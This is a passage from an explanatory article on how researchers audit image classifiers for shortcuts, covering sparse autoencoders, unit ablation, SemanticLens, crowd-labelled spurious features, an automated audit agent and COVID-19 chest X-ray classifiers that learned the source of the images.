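The biggest limitation is that the examiner has to think of the concept in advance. An examiner who doesn't suspect that the classifier relies on rulers won't collect pictures of them. Other methods extract concepts from the classifier automatically. Serre Lab's *LENS Project* shows the results of one such method for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For "espresso", it lists black coffee, foam and latte art, but also the cup's handle, which the lab calls a bias.

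Knowing whether such a list accurately describes the classifier is harder. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) argues that reported improvements in this accuracy came partly from how researchers measured it. An explanation built from random concepts should score worse than one built from the extracted concepts, but earlier measures failed this check.

### Why units mix meanings, and how sparse autoencoders separate them

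The shared feature for baseballs and shark mouths is not unusual. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) describe a unit in a ResNet-50 that helps recognise both burritos and German shorthaired pointers, apparently because both have a spotted texture. They found that units mix meanings more in narrow networks than in wide ones, and more in vision transformers than in ResNets. The usual explanation is that a network needs to represent more things than it has units.

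Suppose a layer has only two units, a and b. Snow produces the activations (1, 0), a ruler produces (0, 1) and fur produces (0.6, 0.8). Unit a responds to snow and fur, and unit b responds to rulers and fur. This causes little confusion if these things rarely appear together. But an examiner who sees the activations (0.6, 0.8) could be looking at the response to fur, or at weaker responses to snow and a ruler combined.

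A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to describe such activations with as few features as possible. Its encoder turns the layer's activations x into a longer list of features, and its decoder uses the features to reconstruct the activations:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = d₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each eᵢ is a set of encoder weights and each cᵢ is a constant. Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1 in the layer's activation space, and d₀ is a constant starting point. Training minimizes this loss over the activations from many images:

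loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs no labels or list of concepts.

In the example, the autoencoder can reconstruct (0.6, 0.8) perfectly in two ways. Fur with an activation of 1 has a penalty of λ, while snow at 0.6 and a ruler at 0.8 have a combined penalty of 1.4λ, so training favours fur. An encoder that makes this choice could look like this:

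| Feature | Encoder | At (1, 0) | At (0, 1) | At (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | max(0, a − 3b/4) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruler | max(0, b − 4a/3) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fur | max(0, 2.5a + 2.5b − 2.5) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each feature now has one meaning, and the examiner can name it by looking at the photographs that activate it most. But the method assumes that each photograph contains few features. If a photograph contains a little snow and most of a ruler, its activations are the same as those for fur, so the autoencoder still activates the fur feature.

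Researchers have used sparse autoencoders on several kinds of image model, including chest X-ray classifiers. *ConceptScope* (2025) used one to look for biases in image datasets. It recovered the known link between waterbirds and watery backgrounds, and found unannotated biases in ImageNet, such as objects that often appear together. In *BlueGlass*, Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025) used sparse autoencoders on vision-language object detectors and also reported finding spurious correlations.

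### Doubts about sparse autoencoders in 2026

Two autoencoders trained on the same network with different random seeds may learn different features, so an examiner who trains only one may miss a shortcut that another would reveal. Most of the recent evidence about this comes from language models and may not carry over fully to image classifiers.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that many features don't recur across random seeds. The ones that do recur contribute most to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of wording. As a group, though, they occupy similar regions of the activation space in each run, as if each run divided the same space into different features.

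Feature stability seems to depend heavily on how many features the autoencoder may use at once. A common design drops the penalty and keeps only the k features with the highest scores. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which also used text for training, features became more stable with more training when k was 64 or 128, but almost none recurred when k was 256, however long the training lasted.

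*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a feature stays active when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning. In the language model GPT-2, rare features stayed active 64.5 percent of the time on average when k was 32, but only 49.7 percent when k was 128. The autoencoder's reconstructions improved over the same range, so a developer who chose k by reconstruction error alone would have picked the less reliable setting. A comparable test for images would use two photographs of the same mole from slightly different angles. Rare features matter especially to an examiner because a shortcut may appear in only a few images.

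It is also unclear how much the training contributes. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which part of the network stayed at its random starting values. On a language-model test that used five features to predict a property of the text, the partly random versions scored only 3 to 8 percent lower. A version whose decoder could move only slightly from its random start reconstructed the activations about as well as a fully trained one. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features correspond to anything the model uses.

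*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matched similar features from sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds on DINOv2, an image network, and tested whether switching off either feature in a pair had the same effect on the network's output. The share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The study recommends reporting this share separately from the similarity of the features' directions, since similar directions don't guarantee the same effect.

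When checking a classifier, these problems are more serious if the autoencoder finds nothing. If it finds a ruler feature, the examiner can erase the ruler from some photographs and see whether the classifier's answers change, so it doesn't matter much whether another seed would have found the same feature. But the classifier may still rely on rulers even if the autoencoder finds no ruler feature.

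### Present or used

A classifier can represent snow without using it to recognise wolves. An ImageNet network might have a snow unit because it helps with "snowmobile", while the connections from that unit to "wolf" have no effect. Photographs that strongly activate the unit, a high overlap score, or a linear classifier that can read snow from the activations show only that the information is present. TCAV also uses the gradient of the wolf score to measure how sensitive that score is to snow, but only for small changes in the activations.

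To find out whether a classifier uses a feature, the examiner has to intervene on the network, for example by setting one unit's activation to zero and leaving the rest unchanged. According to *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), switching off one unit usually has little effect on overall accuracy but can seriously reduce accuracy on a few classes.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues did this for "ski resort" in their scene classifier. The four most important of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows how well the network distinguished ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing would get 50 percent:

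| Units switched off | Accuracy on "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Switching off the 20 most important units reduced accuracy over all 365 scenes only from 53.3 to 52.6 percent, so the damage was specific to ski resorts and a few other scenes. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on the training images and measured the effects on separate ones, so they did not simply pick units that happened to matter in the test. Repeating the experiment for every scene gave similar results, with accuracy falling to 53.0 percent on average.

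These experiments show that the network uses its snow unit to recognize ski resorts. That isn't evidence of a fault, since most people would say snow is a good reason to call something a ski resort.

Switching off a unit can also mislead. If several units carry the same information, switching one off may change nothing, just as covering only the wolf or only the snow changed nothing in the classifier that accepted either. If a unit has two meanings, switching it off affects both. Editing the image avoids these problems because it changes the input to every unit at once. If erasing the snow changes "wolf" to "husky", the classifier relied on something in the part that changed, however the network stored it. But the edit may introduce unnatural traces, and it doesn't show which units were responsible. Examiners get the best evidence when both interventions agree.

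### SemanticLens, from units to an audit

Dreyer and colleagues at Fraunhofer HHI developed SemanticLens, which combines many of these steps into an audit. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the method in August 2025 (Fraunhofer HHI, 2025). The detailed results are in the researchers' January 2025 preprint.

They demonstrated it on "ox", one of the 1,000 labels of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each unit, the software collects the 30 photographs that activate it most and uses an extension of LRP to crop them to the part that matters for the unit. The cropped images then go into CLIP, a model trained to place pictures and matching descriptions close together in one space. Averaging the 30 resulting positions gives a vector that represents the unit.

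The examiner writes two lists of descriptions. For "ox", the valid list included curved horns and a wide muzzle, and the spurious list included palm tree, cart, Indian person and copyright watermark. The software places these descriptions in the same space and calculates how well a unit u matches each list:

alignment = maximum over the list of [cos(u, description) − cos(u, empty description)]

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. If a unit has a cosine of 0.27 with "palm tree" and 0.21 with an empty description, its alignment with "palm tree" is 0.06. Subtracting the second cosine removes the similarity the unit would have with any text.

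Next, the software estimates how much each unit contributes to the "ox" score on test photographs, again using an extension of LRP. If a palm tree unit contributes nothing to this score, the audit can ignore it. A unit that contributes a lot and matches neither list needs a closer look. Examining these unmatched units partly solves the problem of having to guess concepts in advance. Dreyer and colleagues looked at the example photographs for such units and found units for palm trees, Indian people and watermarks. Many of the ImageNet photographs of oxen show farmers ploughing or driving carts. The unit for Indian people also contributed to the "rickshaw" and "butcher shop" scores.

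Finally, they tested whether these features changed the classifier's output. They used an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to make pictures that contained the spurious features but no ox, and used AUC to compare the "ox" scores of these pictures with those of real ox photographs. A low AUC is bad here because it means that the pictures without an ox often score higher than the real ox photographs.

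When the pictures contained only one spurious feature, the AUC was above 0.98. The network almost always gave real oxen a higher score, so no single feature was very harmful. When the pictures showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five labels for more than half of them. An examiner who tested each feature separately would have underestimated the problem.

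A comparison with another network makes this result more convincing. The audit had found a palm tree unit that mattered for "ox" in the ResNet but not in a VGG-16. When Dreyer and colleagues replaced a savanna background with palm trees, the ResNet reacted much more than the VGG-16, as expected from the audit. However, Stable Diffusion also learned from photographs in which carts and oxen appear together, so it may have drawn something slightly ox-like even when the prompt didn't ask for it.

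Dreyer and colleagues repeated the alignment step for 26 other ImageNet classes. In every class, some units contributing to the score matched spurious or background features instead of features on the valid list. These included snow for "shovel", a child for "screwdriver" and a Black person for "steel drum". The result suggests that such features are common, but not how much harm the features do, because the test with generated images covered only "ox".

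The result also depends on what the researchers put on the valid lists. Their list for "red fox" includes "running through snow", so a unit that responds to snow could count as valid for foxes even though it is spurious for shovels. A unit that responds to a valid feature will look suspicious if nobody listed it. The labels given to units can also be wrong. In a test that generated pictures of each proposed label and measured how strongly the unit responded, SemanticLens did about as well as two other naming methods on ResNets, but often worse on VGG networks when the list of possible labels was long.

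The most practical test was on a VGG-16 that distinguishes melanoma from other skin conditions. The researchers used a version of CLIP trained on skin images and took their valid concepts mostly from the ABCDE rule, which doctors use to check for asymmetry, irregular borders, varied colour, large diameter and change over time. The network had units for several of these signs, but also for measurement scales, blue plasters and red skin. The scale units contributed slightly more to "melanoma", while the plaster and red-skin units contributed strongly to "other".

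They tried two repairs. First, they switched off the units for spurious features, 40 of the 512 in the layer they examined. Second, they removed the affected training images and retrained the network with artificial rulers, plasters and red tints added at random, so that these features no longer predicted the label. Both repairs improved accuracy on images without such features, with accuracy on melanoma rising from 71.4 to as much as 72.8 percent.

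Dreyer and colleagues then added the spurious features to clean test images and found that switching off the 40 units had barely helped. A red tint still reduced the repaired network's accuracy on samples without melanoma by more than 20 percent. Other units most likely carried the same information, although a tint over the whole picture may also affect the network differently from skin that is really red. The original network had treated red skin as evidence for "other", the label for everything except melanoma, so one might have expected a tint to make it more accurate on those samples.

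Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to all three features. SemanticLens had therefore identified the right features to worry about, but not every place where the network stored them. If the researchers had tested only on clean images, the higher accuracy would have suggested that switching off the identified units had worked.

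## Audits of classifiers trained on everyday photographs

Dreyer and colleagues generated test pictures for only one ImageNet label, "ox". Other researchers have audited hundreds of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Each label, such as "hummingbird" or "hard disc", has about 1,300 training photographs, and researchers test on about 50,000 other photographs in total. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) chose ImageNet because it is the most widely used large benchmark for image classification. Its test photographs also come with hand-drawn boxes around the objects.

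Anyone can download classifiers trained on ImageNet, so researchers can compare dozens of networks that learned from the same photographs. People can judge whether a bird feeder is part of a hummingbird without special training, whereas it takes a dermatologist to judge a feature of a mole. ImageNet classifiers are rarely finished products, but developers often start from one when training a classifier for another task.

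### Asking people which features belong to the object

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2022) asked crowd workers to judge what individual units in a ResNet-50 respond to. The network had been adversarially trained, meaning it was trained on photographs altered slightly in whatever way most increases its error. Such networks are less accurate, but their units are easier to interpret.

To choose units, the researchers multiplied each unit's average activation on the photographs the network assigned to a class by the unit's weight in that class's score. For example, if a unit averages 2.0 on photographs the network classified as "drake" and its weight is 0.3, it contributes an average of 0.6 to the "drake" score. They took the five units with the largest contributions for each of 232 classes, which gave 1,160 class-unit pairs.

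Singla and Feizi had five workers examine each of 1,160 features, five for each of 232 classes. The workers saw the five photographs that most activated the feature's unit in the network, heat maps of where the unit responded, and copies of the photographs altered to exaggerate the feature. They then decided whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 160 features were spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. All five features were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". The classes were not a random sample, because Singla and Feizi picked those on which several networks did especially well or badly.

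They then tested whether ordinary classifiers depend on these features. For each feature, they added mild random noise to the region the unit marked in 65 photographs and measured how much accuracy a normally trained ResNet-50 lost. On "drake", a male duck, the model's accuracy without noise was 95.4 percent. Noise on parts of the bird, such as the head, lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 percentage points, while noise on spurious regions, such as the water, lowered it by at least 41.5 points.

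Few classes were this extreme. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 percent more than noise on some core feature (one that belongs to the object). This comparison is lenient because it can pair the spurious feature whose noise did the most damage with the core feature whose noise did the least. Across all classes, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise in spurious regions as from noise in core regions. Singla and Feizi concluded that the networks don't distinguish between spurious and core features.

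As with other edits, the classifier may react to the noise itself, such as the texture it adds to smooth water. Singla and Feizi repeated the test with noise of similar overall strength in both kinds of region and saw similar trends, but this doesn't rule out the problem. The test also can't show whether water without a duck would be enough for the label "drake".

### Sorting photographs by their spurious features

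Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended the crowd study to all 1,000 classes. Of 5,000 pairs of a class and a unit, 630 were spurious, spread over 357 classes. To measure the effect on accuracy, they left the photographs unedited and ranked them by how strongly they showed the spurious features of their class:

spuriosity = average over the class's spurious units of (activation − class mean) / standard deviation

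Suppose the otter class has one spurious unit, for water, whose activation has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A photograph with an activation of 3.0 then scores 2. Photographs near the top of the otter ranking show a lot of water, and those near the bottom show otters on land.

Moayeri and colleagues compared the accuracy of 89 classifiers on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked test photographs in each of the 357 classes. All 89 were less accurate on the lowest-ranked photographs, by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points. Each classifier's ordinary accuracy score already included these errors, but nobody had sorted the photographs in a way that revealed the pattern.

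The classifiers also tended to have large gaps on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of classifiers. Moayeri and colleagues concluded that shortcuts depend more on the training photographs than on the type of network or the training method. That is plausible, but every classifier was tested on the same 20 photographs per class. If a few of the otters on land were also blurred or half hidden, all the classifiers would do worse on them, and the correlation would rise for a reason unrelated to water.

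In 15.7 percent of the classes, accuracy was instead lower when the spurious feature was prominent. For "car wheel", whose spurious feature was the body of a car, it was 54.2 percentage points lower. A car body is strong evidence for one of ImageNet's several car labels, so the classifiers presumably chose one of those. Nearly two-thirds of the spurious features Moayeri and colleagues identified were core features of some other class. In the classes with the largest drops, many of the photographs were mislabeled or showed several objects, so some of the answers counted as errors were reasonable.

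### Graffiti without a freight car

In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a spurious feature alone can produce an object's label. They looked for photographs that contain the feature but not the object, and checked whether classifiers still gave the object's label.

To find candidate features, they examined combinations of units instead of single units. For each class, they used principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most, on the training photographs. The score for a label then splits into a constant and one contribution from each component:

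score = constant + α₁ + α₂ + … + α₂₀₄₈

One of the hummingbird components responded to bird feeders. A feeder is visible in 15 percent of the hummingbird training photographs, and part of one in another 15 percent.

The researchers used feature visualisation, starting from a plain grey image, to show what raised the contribution of each of the 128 components that varied most. They kept the ten components whose images the classifier assigned to the class most confidently. One researcher then compared each image with five training photographs and their Grad-CAM maps. A feature counted only if the generated image showed mainly something other than the object, all five photographs contained it, and the maps marked it. This comparison took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 features in 230 classes remained.

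Neuhaus and colleagues then sorted the 9 million photographs in OpenImages, another public collection, by a component's contribution. The top results included graffiti on walls that four classifiers all labelled "freight car", eucalyptus leaves that all four labelled "koala", and bird feeders and red flowers that all four labelled "hummingbird". Three of the four had not been used to find the features. The classifiers chose "hummingbird" even when a feeder had bees on it, although "bee" is also an ImageNet label.

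An ordinary test on ImageNet would not have revealed the problem with feeders. In the training photographs, these feeders appear only under the label "hummingbird", so a test set from the same source contains few that could lead to a wrong answer. Testing does reveal other shortcuts. For example, classifiers labelled many fountains "fireboat" because fireboats spray jets of water. "Fountain" is also an ImageNet label, so a confusion matrix would include those errors.

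For 100 of the features, the researchers collected 75 photographs per feature and used AUC to compare the scores of these photographs with those of real test photographs of the class. As in the "ox" test, a lower AUC means the classifier relies more heavily on the spurious feature.

| Classifier | Training photographs | Accuracy | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used for the search | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
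| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger collection, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| BEiT-L | Larger collection, then ImageNet | 88.6% | 0.921 |

The larger collection, ImageNet-21k, has separate labels for some of the spurious features, including bird feeders and eucalyptus. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k reduced the reliance on these features but didn't remove it. VOLO-D5 and the second ConvNeXt-L were almost equally accurate, but VOLO-D5 was clearly more likely to mistake a spurious feature for the object.

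Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of their four classifiers got it wrong, so the AUCs don't measure how often classifiers make such mistakes on ordinary photographs. Comparing the AUCs of different classifiers is more informative, especially for classifiers that weren't used to select the photographs.

### Correct labels from 5 percent of the pixels

In 2021, Carter, Jain and colleagues reported in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* that classifiers could label photographs confidently and correctly from scattered pixels that mean nothing to people.

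One audit mostly used photographs from CIFAR-10, which have only 1,024 pixels each. For each photograph, software repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal reduced the classifier's confidence least. The last 5 percent of pixels to remain, about 51, kept their original colours, and the rest became a uniform background. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on different versions of the photographs.

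| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full photographs | Full photographs | 95.2% |
| Full photographs | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Full photographs | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

Four people labeled 100 of the reduced photographs with an average accuracy of 19.2 percent, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. People label about 94 percent of the full photographs correctly.

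For ImageNet, the researchers used a faster version of the procedure on the Inception v3 network. On average, 9 percent of a photograph's pixels were enough for the network to be at least 90 percent confident. These pixels were often near the border, away from the object. In one photograph of a pizza, the pixels traced the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

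Carter and colleagues argue that these pixels are a real statistical signal of the label, because a classifier trained only on them did almost as well on new photographs as one trained on full photographs. The same held when they selected the pixels with one type of network and trained another type on them.

However, the second network may learn partly from which pixels were selected. The software chose the pixels to preserve the first network's answer, so their arrangement could reveal that answer even if their colours didn't. Training on random pixels doesn't test for this, because a random arrangement reveals nothing about the answer. When Carter and colleagues gave one ResNet-18's selected pixels to another ResNet-18 trained on full photographs, it was only 25.8 percent accurate. They took this as evidence that different networks rely on different patterns. It also suggests that the selected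 pixels aren't strong evidence for the label to every competent classifier.

The experiment shows only that the unmasked pixels are sufficient for the classification, not that the classifier ignores the rest of a complete photograph. A photograph with 95 percent of its pixels masked is also unlike anything in the training set, so the classifier's confidence on it may reveal little about how it behaves in normal use.

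Relying on a real signal can still be a defect if the signal is missing from photographs from other sources. Carter and colleagues found some evidence of this when they randomly dropped a fifth of the pixels during both training and testing of the ResNet-18. The network then needed more pixels to reach a confident answer. Its accuracy fell from 95.2 to 94.2 percent on ordinary photographs but rose from 75.1 to 80.4 percent on artificially corrupted ones. This may be because it relied less on a few pixels, but dropping pixels also trains the network directly to handle some kinds of corruption.

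If a classifier relies on pixels that look meaningless to people, an accurate attribution map will look like nonsense. Carter and colleagues therefore warn against judging maps by whether they match human expectations, since a method that favours sensible-looking maps could hide the classifier's reliance on those pixels.

### Automated audits since 2025

In the earlier audits, people had to look at the evidence for every class. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) gave this work to an AI agent called SAIA. The agent runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model that can also read images, and needs only the classifier's scores.

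SAIA begins with the real photographs that score highest for a label and proposes explanations for their scores. To test them, it generates new images or edits existing ones, for example by changing the colour of a suit, and runs them through the classifier. Once it selects an explanation, a separate copy of the language model writes descriptions of ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. If the classifier's scores don't separate the two groups, SAIA revises its explanation and starts again. Most runs stop after two to four rounds. Ten rounds cost about $3 and take roughly two to three hours.

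Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial classifiers that they had built to rely on known attributes. Each combined an object detector with a second model that checked for an attribute. One "bird" classifier, for example, returned the full score for a bird on a beach and a reduced score for a bird anywhere else. GPT-4 then judged whether SAIA's explanation or one from a simpler method was closer to the truth. When the built-in reliance was strong, GPT-4 chose SAIA's explanation about 60 percent of the time against each of three simpler methods, where 50 percent would be a tie. This comparison doesn't measure how often SAIA's explanations were correct.

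In a smaller, more direct test, five classifiers gave a full score only when two attributes were both present, such as a wooden bench on a beach. SAIA identified both attributes in four of the five. Another five classifiers gave a full score when either attribute was present, and SAIA identified both in only one of these. Li and colleagues suspect that SAIA stops looking once it has found one explanation. Missing an attribute is a serious weakness in an audit, because a classifier with one obvious shortcut may have others.

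SAIA also examined two widely used models that weren't ImageNet classifiers. It concluded that CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom, and that a driving version of the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Li and colleagues checked these findings on real photographs. The average pedestrian score was 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one, a larger difference than in the generated images. For CLIP, the classroom made less difference in real photographs (0.25 with it, 0.23 without) than in generated ones (0.22 with it, 0.17 without). People on crosswalks may also be closer to the camera or less hidden, so the pedestrian result should be followed up with edited photographs.

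A second approach maps how features inside a vision transformer affect each other. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It represents the input to each layer with a few active features, then uses them to predict part of what that layer and later ones compute. Its weights show how strongly each feature feeds into features in later layers. Chen and colleagues multiplied this strength by how often the two features are active together, and called the resulting network a concept circuit.

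Replacing the ten most strongly connected features for a class with their average values tested whether the circuits matter. Over 50 ImageNet classes, this lowered the accuracy of a standard vision transformer from 70 to 44 percent. Replacing random features lowered it only to 66 percent.

Chen and colleagues search for shortcuts by flagging features that have a strong connection to a class but are rarely active in its photographs. Their method flagged graffiti for "freight car" and a bird feeder for "hummingbird", the same shortcuts that Neuhaus and colleagues had found. This agreement is encouraging, but it covers only two classes and does not show how often the method misses shortcuts or raises false alarms. The method can also miss shortcuts that are common in a class's photographs, because it classifies a feature as causal if it has a strong connection and is often active. A ruler that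 appears in 96 percent of cancer photographs would therefore pass as a legitimate feature.

Researchers ran a second test with a known answer, using bird photographs in which the background is the spurious feature. They switched off the features that appeared in the circuit for only one type of background. Accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land, the hardest group, rose from 48 to 71 percent, while switching off the same number of random features lowered it to 22 percent. The circuits therefore helped locate features that carried information about the background. Someone still has to look at pictures to interpret each feature, and the method captures only indirectly how a transformer mixes information between tiles.

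Kang and colleagues used a simpler procedure. A vision transformer can accept an incomplete set of tiles, so they removed each of a photograph's 196 tiles in turn without putting a grey patch in its place. They recorded how far the confidence in the correct label dropped and calculated:

ratio = largest drop from a tile outside the box / largest drop from a tile inside the box

If the most important water tile lowers the confidence in "drake" by 0.06 and the most important duck tile lowers it by 0.04, the ratio is 1.5, and any ratio above 1 suggests a shortcut.

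Three transformers with the same architecture but different training methods differed in how much they relied on the surroundings, even on photographs that all three labelled correctly. Their average ratios on 26,317 such photographs were 0.64, 0.35 and 0.68. The same three classes had the highest average ratios for all three transformers: "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball". Some other photographs had high ratios because of watermarks.

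A high ratio doesn't always mean the classifier is flawed. Some of the bounding boxes in ImageNet miss part of the object, and a ping-pong ball may fit inside a single tile. Recognising a space bar by the keyboard around it is also arguably not a flaw. Removing one tile at a time, like covering one part at a time, can also miss a shortcut that spans many tiles, such as snow.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated the ratio against known spurious features. The closest they came was comparing it with the noise test on 4,375 photographs from *Salient ImageNet*. They counted the two methods as agreeing on a photograph if both indicated a shortcut or neither did. The methods agreed on 59.5 to 79.5 percent of the photographs, depending on the classifier and on whether they used the largest drops or the average ones. Some agreement is expected by chance. Two unrelated tests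 that each flagged 20 percent of the photographs would agree on 68 percent of them (0.8² + 0.2²).

### Missed faults and cheaper tests

The audits leave little doubt that shortcuts are common in classifiers with high scores. Even with strict criteria, Neuhaus and colleagues found harmful shortcuts for 23 percent of ImageNet's labels. Nobody knows how many they missed, because there is no complete list of shortcuts.

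Some evidence suggests that these audits miss many spurious features. The crowd study of 5,000 pairs overlooked the bird feeder, which Neuhaus and colleagues found in the same network by examining the top five components instead of the top five units. Singla and Feizi found more spurious features among the fourth- and fifth-ranked units than among the first three, so units ranked below fifth may well encode others. They also warn that their method could miss features without a clear location, such as a person's gender or race. A list of nameable features would also leave out the pixel patterns that Carter and colleagues describe.

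The number of shortcuts also isn't enough to predict how many errors they will cause in use, because that depends on which photographs the classifier receives. If a classifier labels empty feeders as hummingbirds, a museum sorting bird photographs may never encounter the error, while someone using it with a camera pointed at a garden feeder might get it repeatedly throughout the day.

A simpler test, which needs no access to the network's units, might have found many of the same faults. A developer could run the classifier on millions of photographs from another collection, discard those known to show hummingbirds, and inspect the rest with the highest "hummingbird" scores. Photographs of feeders and red flowers could well rank near the top, but Neuhaus and colleagues did not compare their search with this test. They compared it with another method that looks inside the network.

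Li and colleagues compared SAIA with several methods, including a similar shortcut-finding one that ran no experiments and only described what the highest-scoring images had in common. GPT-4 rated that method's description better than SAIA's about four times in ten, so by this measure SAIA's experiments helped only moderately.

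## Audits of medical image classifiers

Auditors of medical classifiers need doctors, or at least the medical literature, to tell whether a classifier is relying on a sound reason or a shortcut. Anyone can see that a bird feeder isn't part of a hummingbird, but judging whether a brown spot next to a mole has anything to do with cancer takes a dermatologist's knowledge. Auditors also need access to the classifiers, which many developers prefer to sell rather than share.

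### COVID-19 classifiers that recognised the source of an X-ray

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups trained classifiers to detect the disease in chest X-rays, and some reported excellent scores. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee noticed that several of the best-known groups had taken their COVID-19 images from one set of sources and their other images from another. As a result, every difference between the sources, even the lettering on the X-rays, was correlated with the diagnosis.

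DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, gives the full details. The researchers first rebuilt a dataset of this kind. They combined an online collection of 408 X-rays, most of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 X-rays from a US hospital. For comparison, they assembled a second dataset from 1,596 COVID-19 X-rays and 96,270 others, all from one region of Spain. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both:

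| Training images | AUC on new images from the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Online collection and US hospital | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Spanish hospitals | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Since guessing scores 0.5, the first classifier lost about half of its advantage over guessing and the second lost about 60 percent. Nine other network designs had the same problem. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of networks in all, to allow for chance differences in training.

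The researchers checked whether the drop occurred because the Spanish test was harder, since X-rays in scientific papers probably show more obvious disease than ordinary ones. The gap remained after they relabelled the Spanish images to count an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

The external test had revealed the failure without any inspection. To find the cause, the researchers made attribution maps with expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters labeling the left or right side of the body, the arrows on published figures, and the edges of the image.

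The researchers also trained a CycleGAN, a set of networks that learns to turn COVID-19 X-rays into convincing ordinary ones and vice versa. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed letters and changed the brightness at the borders. A CycleGAN learns only from the two groups of images, so it can change features that the classifier ignores. But the altered X-rays reliably flipped the classifiers' labels, so the changes included most of what the classifiers relied on.

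To test one suspect directly, they swapped the letters between a COVID-19 X-ray and an ordinary one. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the classifier's probability of COVID-19:

| X-ray | Log odds before | Log odds after | p before | p after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −13.86 | −0.01 | About 1 in a million | 49.8% |
| COVID-19 | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |

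The letters alone brought an ordinary X-ray close to a COVID-19 diagnosis, and only a few of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The COVID-19 X-ray kept its label, so the classifier must have relied on other features as well, genuine or not. Moving a patient's shoulders into the top corners of the image also raised the score. Repeating both edits on a random sample of X-rays confirmed these effects.

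Some shortcuts could even have helped on the external test. Men were more likely than women to have COVID-19 in both datasets, so a classifier that gave men's X-rays slightly higher scores would have done better on both. Networks of the same design could tell men's X-rays from women's almost perfectly, so the information was available, but this doesn't prove that the COVID-19 classifiers used it. The researchers didn't measure how much of the performance came from real signs of disease, so their conclusion that it was only a minority is an informed judgement.

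Cropping the X-rays to their central 75 percent, to remove the letters, did not improve the external scores of retrained classifiers, presumably because the classifiers relied on other differences instead. Training on X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19 from the same hospitals and period raised the external AUC from 0.70 to 0.80, with about a twentieth as many images.

Several of the original developers had also inspected their classifiers, but they published only one to three maps each and reported no shortcuts. If a shortcut is visible in one map out of five, there is about a 50% chance that none of three randomly chosen maps will show it (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

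Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts* reports evidence that multiple hospitals had installed one of the faulty designs, COVID-Net, though perhaps only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, since doctors mostly relied on laboratory tests. The audit tested retrained copies of the published designs, so it shows the effect of this way of collecting data, not how any particular hospital's model behaved.

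### Making two versions of the same mole

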